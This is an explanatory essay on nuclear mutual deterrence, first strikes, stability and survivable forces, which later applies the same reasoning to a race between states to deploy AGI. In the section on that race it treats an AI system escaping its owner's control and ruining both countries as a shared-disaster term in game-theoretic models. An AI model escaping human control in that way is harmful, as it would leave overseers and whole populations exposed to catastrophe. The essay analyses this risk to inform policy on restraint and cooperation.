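# Mutual deterrence and why it can fail when each side fears the other's lead

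## What deterrence is, and what a first strike could gain

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. It is mutual when two rivals deter each other this way. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons. In Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, the statesman Hermocrates of Syracuse says that people who fear each other think twice before they attack. Nuclear weapons made the idea central to strategy because they could cause in hours destruction on a scale that had taken years in the Second World War. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

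The United States and the Soviet Union spent some four decades in this relationship without going to war with each other, but it is hard to establish how much of that peace deterrence produced. In a doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) concedes that nobody has found a way to measure the effect. Failures of deterrence are visible, at least afterwards, but a success is the absence of an attack, which can have many causes. Much of the theory therefore rests on reasoning about what each side stands to gain or lose, which gets difficult when either side could strike first and each worries that the other is pulling ahead.

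### What a threat needs in order to work

The ministry likens deterrence to a stool that will almost certainly fall over if it lacks any of its three legs, which are capability, credibility and communication. The U.S. Air Force's *Deterrence* (2020) lists the same three elements.

Capability is the means to carry out the threat. William Kaufmann's 1958 definition, which appears in RAND's survey *Deterrence*, allows for two kinds. A country can show that it would defeat an attack, or that it would do the attacker more harm than the prize is worth. Intercontinental missiles made the first kind look unpromising, so Cold War thinking focused mostly on the second. For a nuclear power, the second kind requires a means of retaliation that would survive an attack.

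A threat is credible if the opponent believes the threatener would carry it out. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling tentatively drew a line at the national border. A threat to fight for the homeland is credible even if unstated, but to make a threat to fight for another country credible, a government must have the intention, perhaps by deliberately acquiring it, and persuade others that it does. American promises to defend Western Europe were the hard case of the Cold War. The United States plainly had an interest in keeping a hostile power from dominating the region, but nobody could say how far that interest exceeded its interest in not losing millions of its own citizens.

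Communication means that the opponent understands which act will bring the punishment. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, gave a speech that appeared to place South Korea outside American interests, and North Korea invaded that June. In July 1990 the American ambassador in Baghdad, April Glaspie, appeared to play down her government's interest in Iraq's dispute with Kuwait, which Iraq invaded the following month. RAND judges that both statements were ambiguous enough to weaken deterrence, but it does not read either as permission to invade.

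Deterrence also requires reassurance. Schelling pointed out that a threat to punish an attack works only if the opponent expects to escape punishment by holding back. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to comply. But threats and reassurance conflict. Steps that one state takes for its own safety can make another less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. If the second state responds by arming, the first feels less safe, and both can end up worse off than before.

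### First strikes and what they aim at

A first strike is an attack that opens a war, especially one that targets the opponent's means of retaliation. A second strike is the victim's reply with whatever weapons survive. In the 1950s American officials worried that Soviet bombers might attack the US Strategic Air Command's bombers on their airfields. That would have been a first strike, and a raid on the Soviet Union by the surviving American bombers would have been a second strike. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a first strike. A disarming strike is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate significantly.

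Two books of 1946 gave opposite views of what an attacker should target, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a US Army War College essay collection. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie concluded from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and he saw little use in a surprise attack if the victim could reply in kind. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases" in which each side would attack the other's atomic forces. He argued that it made no sense to waste surprise on cities, which the attacker could easily destroy later. Strategists now call attacks on weapons and command systems counterforce, and attacks on population and industry countervalue.

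Borden's argument implies that if a first strike disarms the victim, the attacker's own cities are safe and the victim's cities are hostages. The attacker can then dictate terms without bombing those cities, which might tempt an aggressor. A strike that destroys only part of the victim's arsenal may still reduce the damage that the attacker suffers. That could appeal even to a government that never wanted the war but had concluded that it was coming anyway.

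American officials took the first of these prizes seriously from early on. In 1947, two years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, a board reporting to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that a surprise atomic attack could ensure the defeat of an initially stronger adversary. NSC-68, an influential early Cold War policy paper, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act as an incitement to war. By Gerson's figures, the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25. This lead of about seventeen to one did not end the worry, because an arsenal deters by the number of weapons that would survive an attack and reach their targets. If a large force was kept on a few airfields, an attack might leave very little of it.

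Attacks also differ in motive. A government launches a preemptive attack because it believes the opponent is about to strike, and a preventive attack because it expects the opponent to become too strong later. RAND's *Striking First* describes preemption as striking first rather than second, and prevention as fighting sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which began by destroying much of the Egyptian air force, is the standard example of preemption. Germany had a strong preventive motive for going to war in 1914, because its leaders believed that Russian industrial growth would soon make victory impossible.

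Everyday usage blurs the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. The American and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, although Iraq was not poised to attack and the invasion was preventive in the usual sense. The two motives can also mix, as they did in July 1914, when several governments wanted to move before their enemies could. The distinction is still worth keeping, partly because preventive wars, though uncommon, are clearly more common than preemptive ones. By RAND's count, the 1967 war may be the only unambiguously preemptive war of the preceding century.

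### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction exists when both sides have a second-strike capability, so neither can attack and survive. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita specifies that the weapons must be safe while the societies are exposed. Each government then knows that even its best-planned first strike would leave the other with enough weapons to inflict catastrophic damage in return.

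It is clearer to treat mutual assured destruction as a fact about two arsenals than as a doctrine governments have adopted, though people often speak of it as one. The fact may hold whether or not anyone likes it, and war plans support this view. James Acton, in his chapter of Colby and Gerson, notes that Soviet planning in the 1960s relied exclusively on preempting an American attack. Soviet planners added options for retaliation from the early 1970s, by which time each country could plainly destroy the other, but they seem to have kept preemption as an option. Acton also doubts that the United States ever gave it up. A country that plans to hit the other side's weapons first is still subject to mutual assured destruction unless the plan would work.

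A government's policy can be to accept mutual deterrence, protect it or try to escape from it. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, chose to protect it. He told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union building retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, and some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy whom the United States could disarm. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles followed the same reasoning. By this reasoning, an accurate missile that could hit a silo is dangerous, as is an interceptor that could protect a population, while an inaccurate missile that could hit only a city is reassuring. This follows from the definition of mutual deterrence, though many people find it perverse.

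Because the condition depends on arsenals, a country can also stop meeting it without changing its own policies. This might happen if a rival gets better sensors or more accurate missiles.

Mutual deterrence does not rule out every war. If nuclear retaliation would be suicidal, a threat to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons is much less credible. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that greater stability at the nuclear level could therefore mean less stability below it, which is now called the stability-instability paradox. Kurita thinks the paradox can now favour nuclear-armed states with weaker conventional forces by giving them room for limited aggression, but he presents this as a hypothesis from theory that still needs testing case by case.

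### Stability in several senses

Strategists borrowed the word "stability" from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance rather than quickly collapsing. Albert Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which circulated in 1958, challenged the common assumption that the nuclear balance would make aggression irrational. He called the balance "precarious" because deterrence depended on forces that could survive an attack. Schelling, who read the essay that year, later recalled that "delicate" meant "unstable".

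Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Acton argues that the two are the same phenomenon on different timescales, because the same fear of a first strike drives both the short-term and long-term responses. A government with that fear can launch its own weapons within minutes or days, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing missiles to better positions over months, and build more missiles over years.

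A RAND report from the late 1980s, which Kurita cites, used the term "first-strike stability" for the incentives that come from the forces themselves. Crisis stability, in that report, also depends on emotion, miscalculation and misperception. Even if two arsenals gave neither side a good reason to strike first, a frightened or badly informed leader might think that they did.

"Strategic stability" is the looser phrase, and readers of official documents should be wary of it. Edward Warner, an American representative at the talks on the New START arms treaty, distinguished three uses:

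- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them;
- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- a regional or global order in which states live in peace and harmony.

The American government usually uses "strategic stability" in the narrowest of these senses, though its 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable" and related words 49 times without defining them. Russian officials have also applied the term to imbalances in conventional forces. Much of the Chinese literature holds that strategic stability requires balance and symmetry, so the classic concept cannot apply directly to an unequal relationship such as China's with the United States.

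Acton's definition is narrower than any of Warner's, because it counts only changes in nuclear posture that come from fear of the other side's first use. The difference matters to a dispute over whether adversaries should fear a disarming strike. Some American strategists want them to, because they think the worry will make adversaries more cautious. Others reply that it will make them quicker to launch. If "stability" covers every reason for using nuclear weapons, both camps can claim to favour it, which hides the trade-off between their positions.

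### How two sides that prefer peace might still fight

Even if two governments both prefer peace to any war, and each knows this about the other, the advantage of striking first could still lead one of them to attack. Schelling and Morton Halperin opened their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* with the warning that modern weapons may give an enormous advantage to the side that starts a war. They thought that both superpowers were to some extent trapped by their own military technology. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's ideas in the Texas National Security Review, describes the resulting worry as one about a war that "no one really desired".

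A preference for peace is enough to rule out a first strike only while peace is available. A leader who doubts that peace will last has to compare possible wars, and some are much worse than others.

A leader could be brought to that point by the fear of being struck first, which Schelling made the centre of his analysis of surprise attack, or by the fear of being overtaken. The second fear is powerful because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

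Not everyone thinks that such fears explain much. In 1988 Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse complained that talk of stability assumed that countries attack mainly because they mistakenly expect an attack, when they actually do so for political aims. Acton grants that politics, economics and ideology are the primary drivers of conflict, but replies that nobody claimed otherwise. Once a quarrel has become severe for whatever reason, he argues, it still matters whether the weapons give either side another reason to attack. This seems right, but it limits the argument, because neither fear is likely to start a war between states with no serious dispute.

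### Why advanced AI enters the subject

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Some strategists compare both to the first atomic bombs because they expect the first owner to gain, at least for a time, power that no rival can match. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. On this view, a state with the only superintelligence might use it to speed up weapons research, break into an enemy's networks or find hidden forces. The state might even win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

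If rivals believed that, both fears would extend to superintelligence, and they could arise before anyone had built one. But the evidence for this belief is much weaker than for the belief about nuclear weapons that it copies. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, whereas the military value of a superintelligence can still only be forecast.

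## Deterrence when the loss would be total

Before 1945, having more guns, ships or aircraft than a rival generally made a country safer. Brodie argued in 1946 that this stops being true of atomic bombs once a limited number can ruin a country. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, he wrote, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. The side with more bombs would run out of targets and would still lose everything to the side with fewer. The argument assumes that enough of the smaller arsenal would survive an attack.

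Frederick Dunn made a similar point about victory in his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the book by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues in which Brodie's argument appeared. A great power that armed to the limit of its strength might have a good chance of eventually winning a war, but Dunn asked what good that would be if its city dwellers had died in the meantime.

The same facts could also support a case for attacking first. In a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, Brodie described what he thought was a widespread view, that if there is no defence against the bomb and numbers give no security, a country must strike first or perish. He thought the prospect of retaliation took away most of the value of surprise, so he wanted American security policy to start from a guaranteed ability to retaliate.

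### What happens to the attacker

A weapon's power to destroy a society does not by itself deter anyone from using it. What matters is whether the attacker would share the destruction, and how. There are three possibilities:

- The attacker escapes harm. In August 1945 Japan had no means of answering the atomic bombs in kind, so their destructiveness gave the United States no selfish reason to hold back.
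- Retaliation destroys the attacker. This is the situation under mutual assured destruction, and it requires a victim who is both able and willing to reply.
- The attacker's own weapon destroys the attacker. The victim's abilities and will are then irrelevant.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. If that had been true, the United States could not have used the bomb even against a defenceless enemy without destroying itself. Calculations made ignition look extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

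In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that would make retaliation almost certain. The device, protected deep underground, could kill everyone on Earth, and a computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Since nobody would have to decide to retaliate, an attacker could not hope that the victim would lose its nerve.

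Kahn thought that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine might do well on every count except control, because nobody could limit the response or call it off once five bombs had exploded and triggered it. Kahn insisted on considering what would happen if deterrence failed, so he rejected the machine even though it might make an attack less likely than any alternative would.

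An attack that set off a nuclear winter is the most serious real candidate for one that would ruin the attacker without any retaliation. A group including Carl Sagan proposed in 1983 that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of them would starve, many in countries that had taken no part. Alan Robock and Owen Toon, who have worked on many such estimates, use the term "self-assured destruction" for the implication that an attacker would also destroy itself.

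Researchers mainly disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional nuclear exchange and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate for long. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and found large uncertainties throughout, from the fires to the lost harvests.

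Even if the theory of nuclear winter were confirmed, not every first strike would be suicidal, because the soot comes mainly from cities. A government planning to hit missile silos in thinly populated country might expect to start far fewer fires. Nuclear winter is therefore a better argument against attacking cities than against a disarming strike, though a leader who took it seriously would also have to consider the fires that the victim's surviving weapons might start.

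### Why retaliate when all is lost?

Without a doomsday machine, deterrence depends on a decision that somebody would have to make after the attack, when retaliation could not bring back the dead. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that carrying out a strategic threat typically hurts both sides, and that the threat is meant to deter beforehand, not to take revenge afterwards. But if a government would have no reason to carry out its threat, an opponent has little reason to believe it.

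A doubtful threat can still deter if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 100 if the victim does not retaliate and to lose 10,000 if it does. Attacking is then a bad bet if the chance of retaliation is above about 1 percent, and few leaders could be 99 percent sure that a devastated enemy with working missiles would not use them.

Threatening general war works less well against smaller provocations, such as a Soviet closure of the roads to West Berlin, because it is hard to believe that a government would bring about its own country's destruction over them. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that cannot credibly threaten to start a general war may still be able to threaten actions that make one more likely.

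Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one of them says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes much more persuasive, because he only has to accept some risk of drowning rather than choose to drown, and the other person can end that risk by rowing.

The chance of war has to be real, and at least partly outside the threatener's control. Announcing that one may or may not choose to retaliate does not help, since the opponent will guess that a government with a free choice would choose to survive. Schelling thought that crises created plenty of real uncertainty, because warnings are ambiguous, officials hold delegated powers, and a hurried decision can depend on who is in the room. He concluded that a country could get into a major war somewhat inadvertently,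 even under responsible and fairly calm leaders.

A side can credibly threaten to risk war over a dispute even when it could not credibly threaten to start one. Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and that getting its way in the dispute is worth 20 to the defender and 15 to the challenger. Neither would choose war over this dispute, but to get its way the defender would accept a risk of war of up to about 2 percent, and the challenger up to about 1.5 percent. If the defender can create a risk between those figures, the challenger should give way. The side that cares more about the dispute therefore has the advantage, provided that both sides know which one that is.

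On Schelling's account, even a small American force in Europe could therefore deter a Soviet invasion without being able to defeat it, because fighting the troops would create a danger of general war that neither government could fully control. He compared the troops to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the probability of detonation rising as the invader advanced. If the threat failed to deter an invasion and the risk of general war was one in twenty, there would still be a nineteen in twenty chance of avoiding it.

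He therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, on which anyone might slip and drag the other side along. Brinkmanship means deliberately stepping onto this slope. He objected to the usual picture of the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump.

Schelling also imagined a machine, a black box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a total war if it hit a certain combination. Once the owner switched it on, he could not stop it until the opponent had met certain demands. Unlike Kahn's machine, which would do nothing until an attack came and then kill everyone, Schelling's box would be dangerous from the day it was switched on. The daily probability therefore had to be small, or the box might start the war before the opponent had time to comply.

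Small risks add up, though. Schelling mentioned a risk of 1 percent for each week that the opponent refuses to comply. If the opponent held out for a year, the total risk would be about 41 percent. Surviving such a crisis does not show that it was safe. If two governments each believe that the other cares less, both may keep raising the risk, expecting the other to give in.

Schelling's method also works only if the opponent can reduce the danger by giving way. A race for a technology that could ruin everyone may not meet this condition if a country that drops out could still be harmed by whatever the winner builds.

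### A race in which failure ruins both sides

The finance scholar David Tan models this worry formally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), which compares a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy AGI. In both, a government decides whether to act now. Acting costs I and succeeds with probability π, which brings a prize worth V. Failure, with probability 1 − π, brings a disaster with a loss of D.

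In the nuclear standoff, success means destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Waiting preserves the peace, which Tan values at about zero. Striking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, so it pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If an attack has a cost of 10, a 90 percent chance of success and a disaster of 1,000 if it fails, the prize has to exceed about 122 to make attacking worthwhile. If the disaster is twice as bad, the prize has to exceed about 233. Better retaliatory forces raise the threshold even faster. If they cut the attacker's chance of success to 10 percent, with the disaster still at 1,000, the prize has to exceed 9,100. This is ordinary deterrence, in which a worse disaster makes an attack less attractive.

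In the AGI race, success means that the system does what its owner intends, and failure means that it escapes control and ruins both countries. The side that deploys first, the leader, keeps most of the prize, and the other side gets a share S. Their expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the disaster is the same in both lines, since staying out of the race does not protect the follower from the leader's mistake. Tan assumes that a side will deploy as soon as leading is better than following. When one payoff is set equal to the other, the disaster cancels, and the trigger for deployment is

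I / ((1 − 2S)π).

If the cost is 10, the chance of success is 50 percent and the loser gets nothing, each side will deploy once the prize is worth 20. That holds whether the disaster would cost 1,000 or a million. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only above a second threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

which is 1,020 for a disaster of 1,000. For any prize between 20 and 1,020, both sides rush to do something that each expects to make it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

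Tan also correctly claims that the region widens as the disaster gets worse, but the paper contains a sign error. It defines the width as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which would make it negative and shrinking, when it should be the upper minus the lower, which is 1,000 in this example. If the disaster is twice as bad, the upper threshold rises to 2,020, the lower one stays at 20, and the width doubles to 2,000.

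The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters, because a system that is likely to fail is unlikely to deliver the prize. If the chance of success falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the trigger rises from 20 to 1,000. So even in Tan's model, a government that was almost sure its system would fail would probably hold back.

The cancellation also requires each side to think the other is as safe as itself. If a government thinks it would be more careful than its rival, a bigger potential disaster gives it a stronger reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example above, a government that puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 49 percent would deploy even for a prize of zero. If it instead put its rival's chance at 60 percent, it would not deploy unless the prize reached 220.

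Sharing the prize helps little unless the shares are nearly equal. Promising the loser a quarter of the prize raises the trigger only from 20 to 40. The loser would have to receive about 49.5 percent of the prize for both sides to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would do little to slow the race. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the trigger. On this view, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

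### Would the rival deploy anyway?

These results compare deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, but omit the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the other numbers are as before. Deploying first is then worth −460 and following is worth −500, so a government that has to choose between them should deploy first. But if neither side deploys, both get zero, which is far better than either of those outcomes.

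Tan's nuclear calculation does include peace, which explains much of the contrast between the two cases. Suppose instead that a nuclear rival were certain to strike and that the victim would lose the full 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of success, striking first for no prize would be worth −110, much better than −1,000. Deterrence would fail here too, even though each side could destroy the other, because in both cases the rival is certain to act.

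A nuclear power can deter a strike by threatening to retaliate, but a country that has lost the AGI race may be unable to retaliate if the winner takes everything. This does not mean the rival is certain to deploy. The rival faces the same possible disaster, and if it also prefers that nobody deploys, its decision depends on what it expects its opponent to do.

A small change to the model shows how much the certainty matters. Let q be the probability that the rival will deploy if one's own side waits, and suppose that otherwise nothing happens. If the loser gets nothing, the trigger becomes

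(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

With a cost of 10 and a 50 percent chance of success, it takes these values:

| Chance that the rival deploys | Trigger if D = 1,000 | Trigger if D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 120 | 220 |
| 50% | 520 | 1,020 |
| 0% | 1,020 | 2,020 |

If there is any chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. For a prize of 100 and a disaster of 1,000, a government should wait if it thinks there is more than an 8 percent chance that its rival will wait too. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a rival that holds back has given up for good. If the rival only postpones deployment, the government will face the same choice again later.

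Tan accepts part of this point. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be technically unable to deploy for a long time, the leading side could ignore the race and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But monitoring could also reveal that a rival was about to succeed, and the trailing side might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan distinguishes the model from accounts of whether a race should begin, and assumes that once one has begun, the rival will accelerate by default.

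*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models an earlier step, in which two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the shared risk.

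The outcome depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and a country that lets its rival accelerate alone has a 25 percent chance of winning. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 20, and a country's payoffs are as follows:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
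|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared loss is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both kept to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared loss is 30, each country does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is accelerating or keeping to the baseline. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint can last because neither side gains by abandoning it.

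The table also shows that the two models agree about what happens if the rival accelerates. A country then gains 20 by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 30, because the disaster cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a government should assume its rival will accelerate than about the mathematics.

Several other writers reject that assumption. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. It adds that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower a superpower's military should also expect it to endanger its owner if the owner loses control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a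 model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, calculates how likely a loss of control must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If winning has value W and losing control does harm D, the probability of losing control must exceed W / (W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival.

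But the cost of losing affects how much trust restraint requires. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, keeping to the baseline is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 30, a country would have to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. With a shared cost of 60, one-third would be enough. A larger disaster deters in this model because it makes restraint sensible at lower levels of trust. By the same reasoning, a warning shot that raised both sides' estimate of the danger could make an agreement easier to reach, contrary to Tan's expectation.

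Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If one country accelerates, its rivals can punish it by accelerating in later rounds. This threat supports restraint if countries can detect cheating and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. When AGI could arrive at any moment, there may be no later round to punish a rival in, so the threat is weakest when countries are probably most tempted to accelerate.

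The events Tan cites do not settle the matter. The United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. Tan reads this as consistent with the model, but it is equally consistent with governments that did not believe the warnings and so had no disaster to cancel out of their calculations.

Deterrence could fail even if only one side disbelieved the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and they acknowledge that real governments may not. Suppose that one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other puts it at 1,000. The confident government will accelerate no matter what its rival does. The frightened government then can't prevent the disaster by holding back, and if it knows this, its best reply is to accelerate as well.

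## Forces that can survive a first strike

In the late 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Ten hydrogen bombs could kill millions of people, but Wohlstetter replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that they would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. With a thousand Soviet missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile would need only a 1.5 percent chance of destroying its target.

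Wohlstetter argued that only the ability to strike back after being attacked deters an attack. Many Americans had reacted to the Soviet satellite Sputnik by demanding more and better missiles. He thought they were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons, because one old bomb could destroy many new missiles on the ground.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

A force meant for retaliation has to clear six successive hurdles:

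- operate in peacetime for years, at an affordable cost and without serious accidents;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile defences;
- destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Wohlstetter argued that no weapon did well at all six. The Polaris submarine, then in development, would be hard to find and so likely to survive an attack, but an enemy might jam its communications or destroy the centres that sent its orders. Its small missiles also had little room for decoys to confuse defences. Bombers in the air could survive an attack on their bases, but they spent only about 4 percent of their time flying, often without bombs. The public believed that a third of the American force was always airborne and ready.

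Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point. A squadron might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it might cost about $16 million. Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

He also rejected the idea that uncertainty would always deter an attacker, because the attacker can study the victim's weaknesses and choose when to strike, while the victim must prepare for every plausible plan. The Soviet missile force grew more slowly than he feared, but his method did not depend on that forecast.

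### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6 percent. The result changes quickly as the attack improves:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
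|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

If each launcher has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed in a first strike, a country needs 500 launchers for five to survive on average. It needs only 100 if better protection lowers that chance to 95 percent. Better protection can therefore be worth more than a much larger arsenal.

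The five survivors still have to clear the last four hurdles. If each has an 80 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, only about two destroy their targets. The chance that the victim's retaliation fails completely rises from 0.6 percent to about 13 percent.

How much an arsenal's vulnerability matters depends on how sure an attacker wants to be of escaping retaliation. An attacker with 100 to gain and 10,000 to lose has to be about 99 percent sure. Against 100 independent launchers, that requires a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. Some strategists therefore think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter in a volume from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, calls this view "optimistic".

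The optimistic case depends heavily on weapons surviving or failing independently, though. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of destroying the command system before anyone can order retaliation, the chance of no retaliation is at least 10 percent, whether the victim has 100 launchers or 10,000. Hermann's study of crisis stability between the superpowers describes growing alarm in the early and mid-1980s that a small nuclear attack, sabotage or jamming could disrupt American command systems. The United States spent heavily on improving these systems in the second half of the decade. Cyberattacks have since added another way for a single failure to disable many weapons.

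A breakthrough in finding hidden weapons could have the same effect. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of learning to track all 100 launchers, and otherwise finds none. Five launchers still survive on average, as in the independent case, but the chance that none survives is 95 percent instead of 0.6 percent. The average number of survivors can therefore be a poor guide to whether a disarming strike would work.

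### Submarines, mobile launchers and silos

Nuclear powers mainly protect their missiles by hiding them or hardening their launch sites. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* notes that the United States and Russia have invested heavily in both. The variety is useful because a breakthrough against one kind of force may leave the others intact.

Submarines at sea are usually the hardest targets, because an attacker has to find them first. In port they are easy to find and destroy. A small fleet is less secure because it may have only one boat at sea. Britain has four missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol, so an enemy would sometimes need to find only one boat to locate Britain's whole deterrent at sea. Submarines can also have trouble receiving orders, since ordinary radio signals do not travel far through seawater.

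Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads or into forests. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Radar satellites, drones and AI-aided tracking may now make mobile missiles easier to find. A launcher kept in a known garrison during peacetime also needs enough warning to leave before an attack.

A missile silo is an underground shaft of concrete and steel. The enemy almost certainly knows where it is, so the missile's survival depends on how far the attacker's warheads miss. According to Scientific American (1983), a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American Minuteman silo to destroy the missile. A silo would therefore survive a miss of a kilometre, an error that would hardly matter in an attack on a city.

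The attacker had other problems besides accuracy. Among the constraints on attacking an opponent's weapons, Leitenberg (2026) lists unreliable missiles, launches by the victim before the attack arrives, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another aimed at the same target.

### An index of first-strike stability

Counting survivors does not show how strongly a government might be tempted to strike first. In 1989 Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND proposed an index for this in their report *First-Strike Stability*. For each side they compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and being struck. The cost includes the damage that a country suffers and, with some weight, its failure to damage the enemy:

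cost = share of own society destroyed + L × share of enemy society left intact

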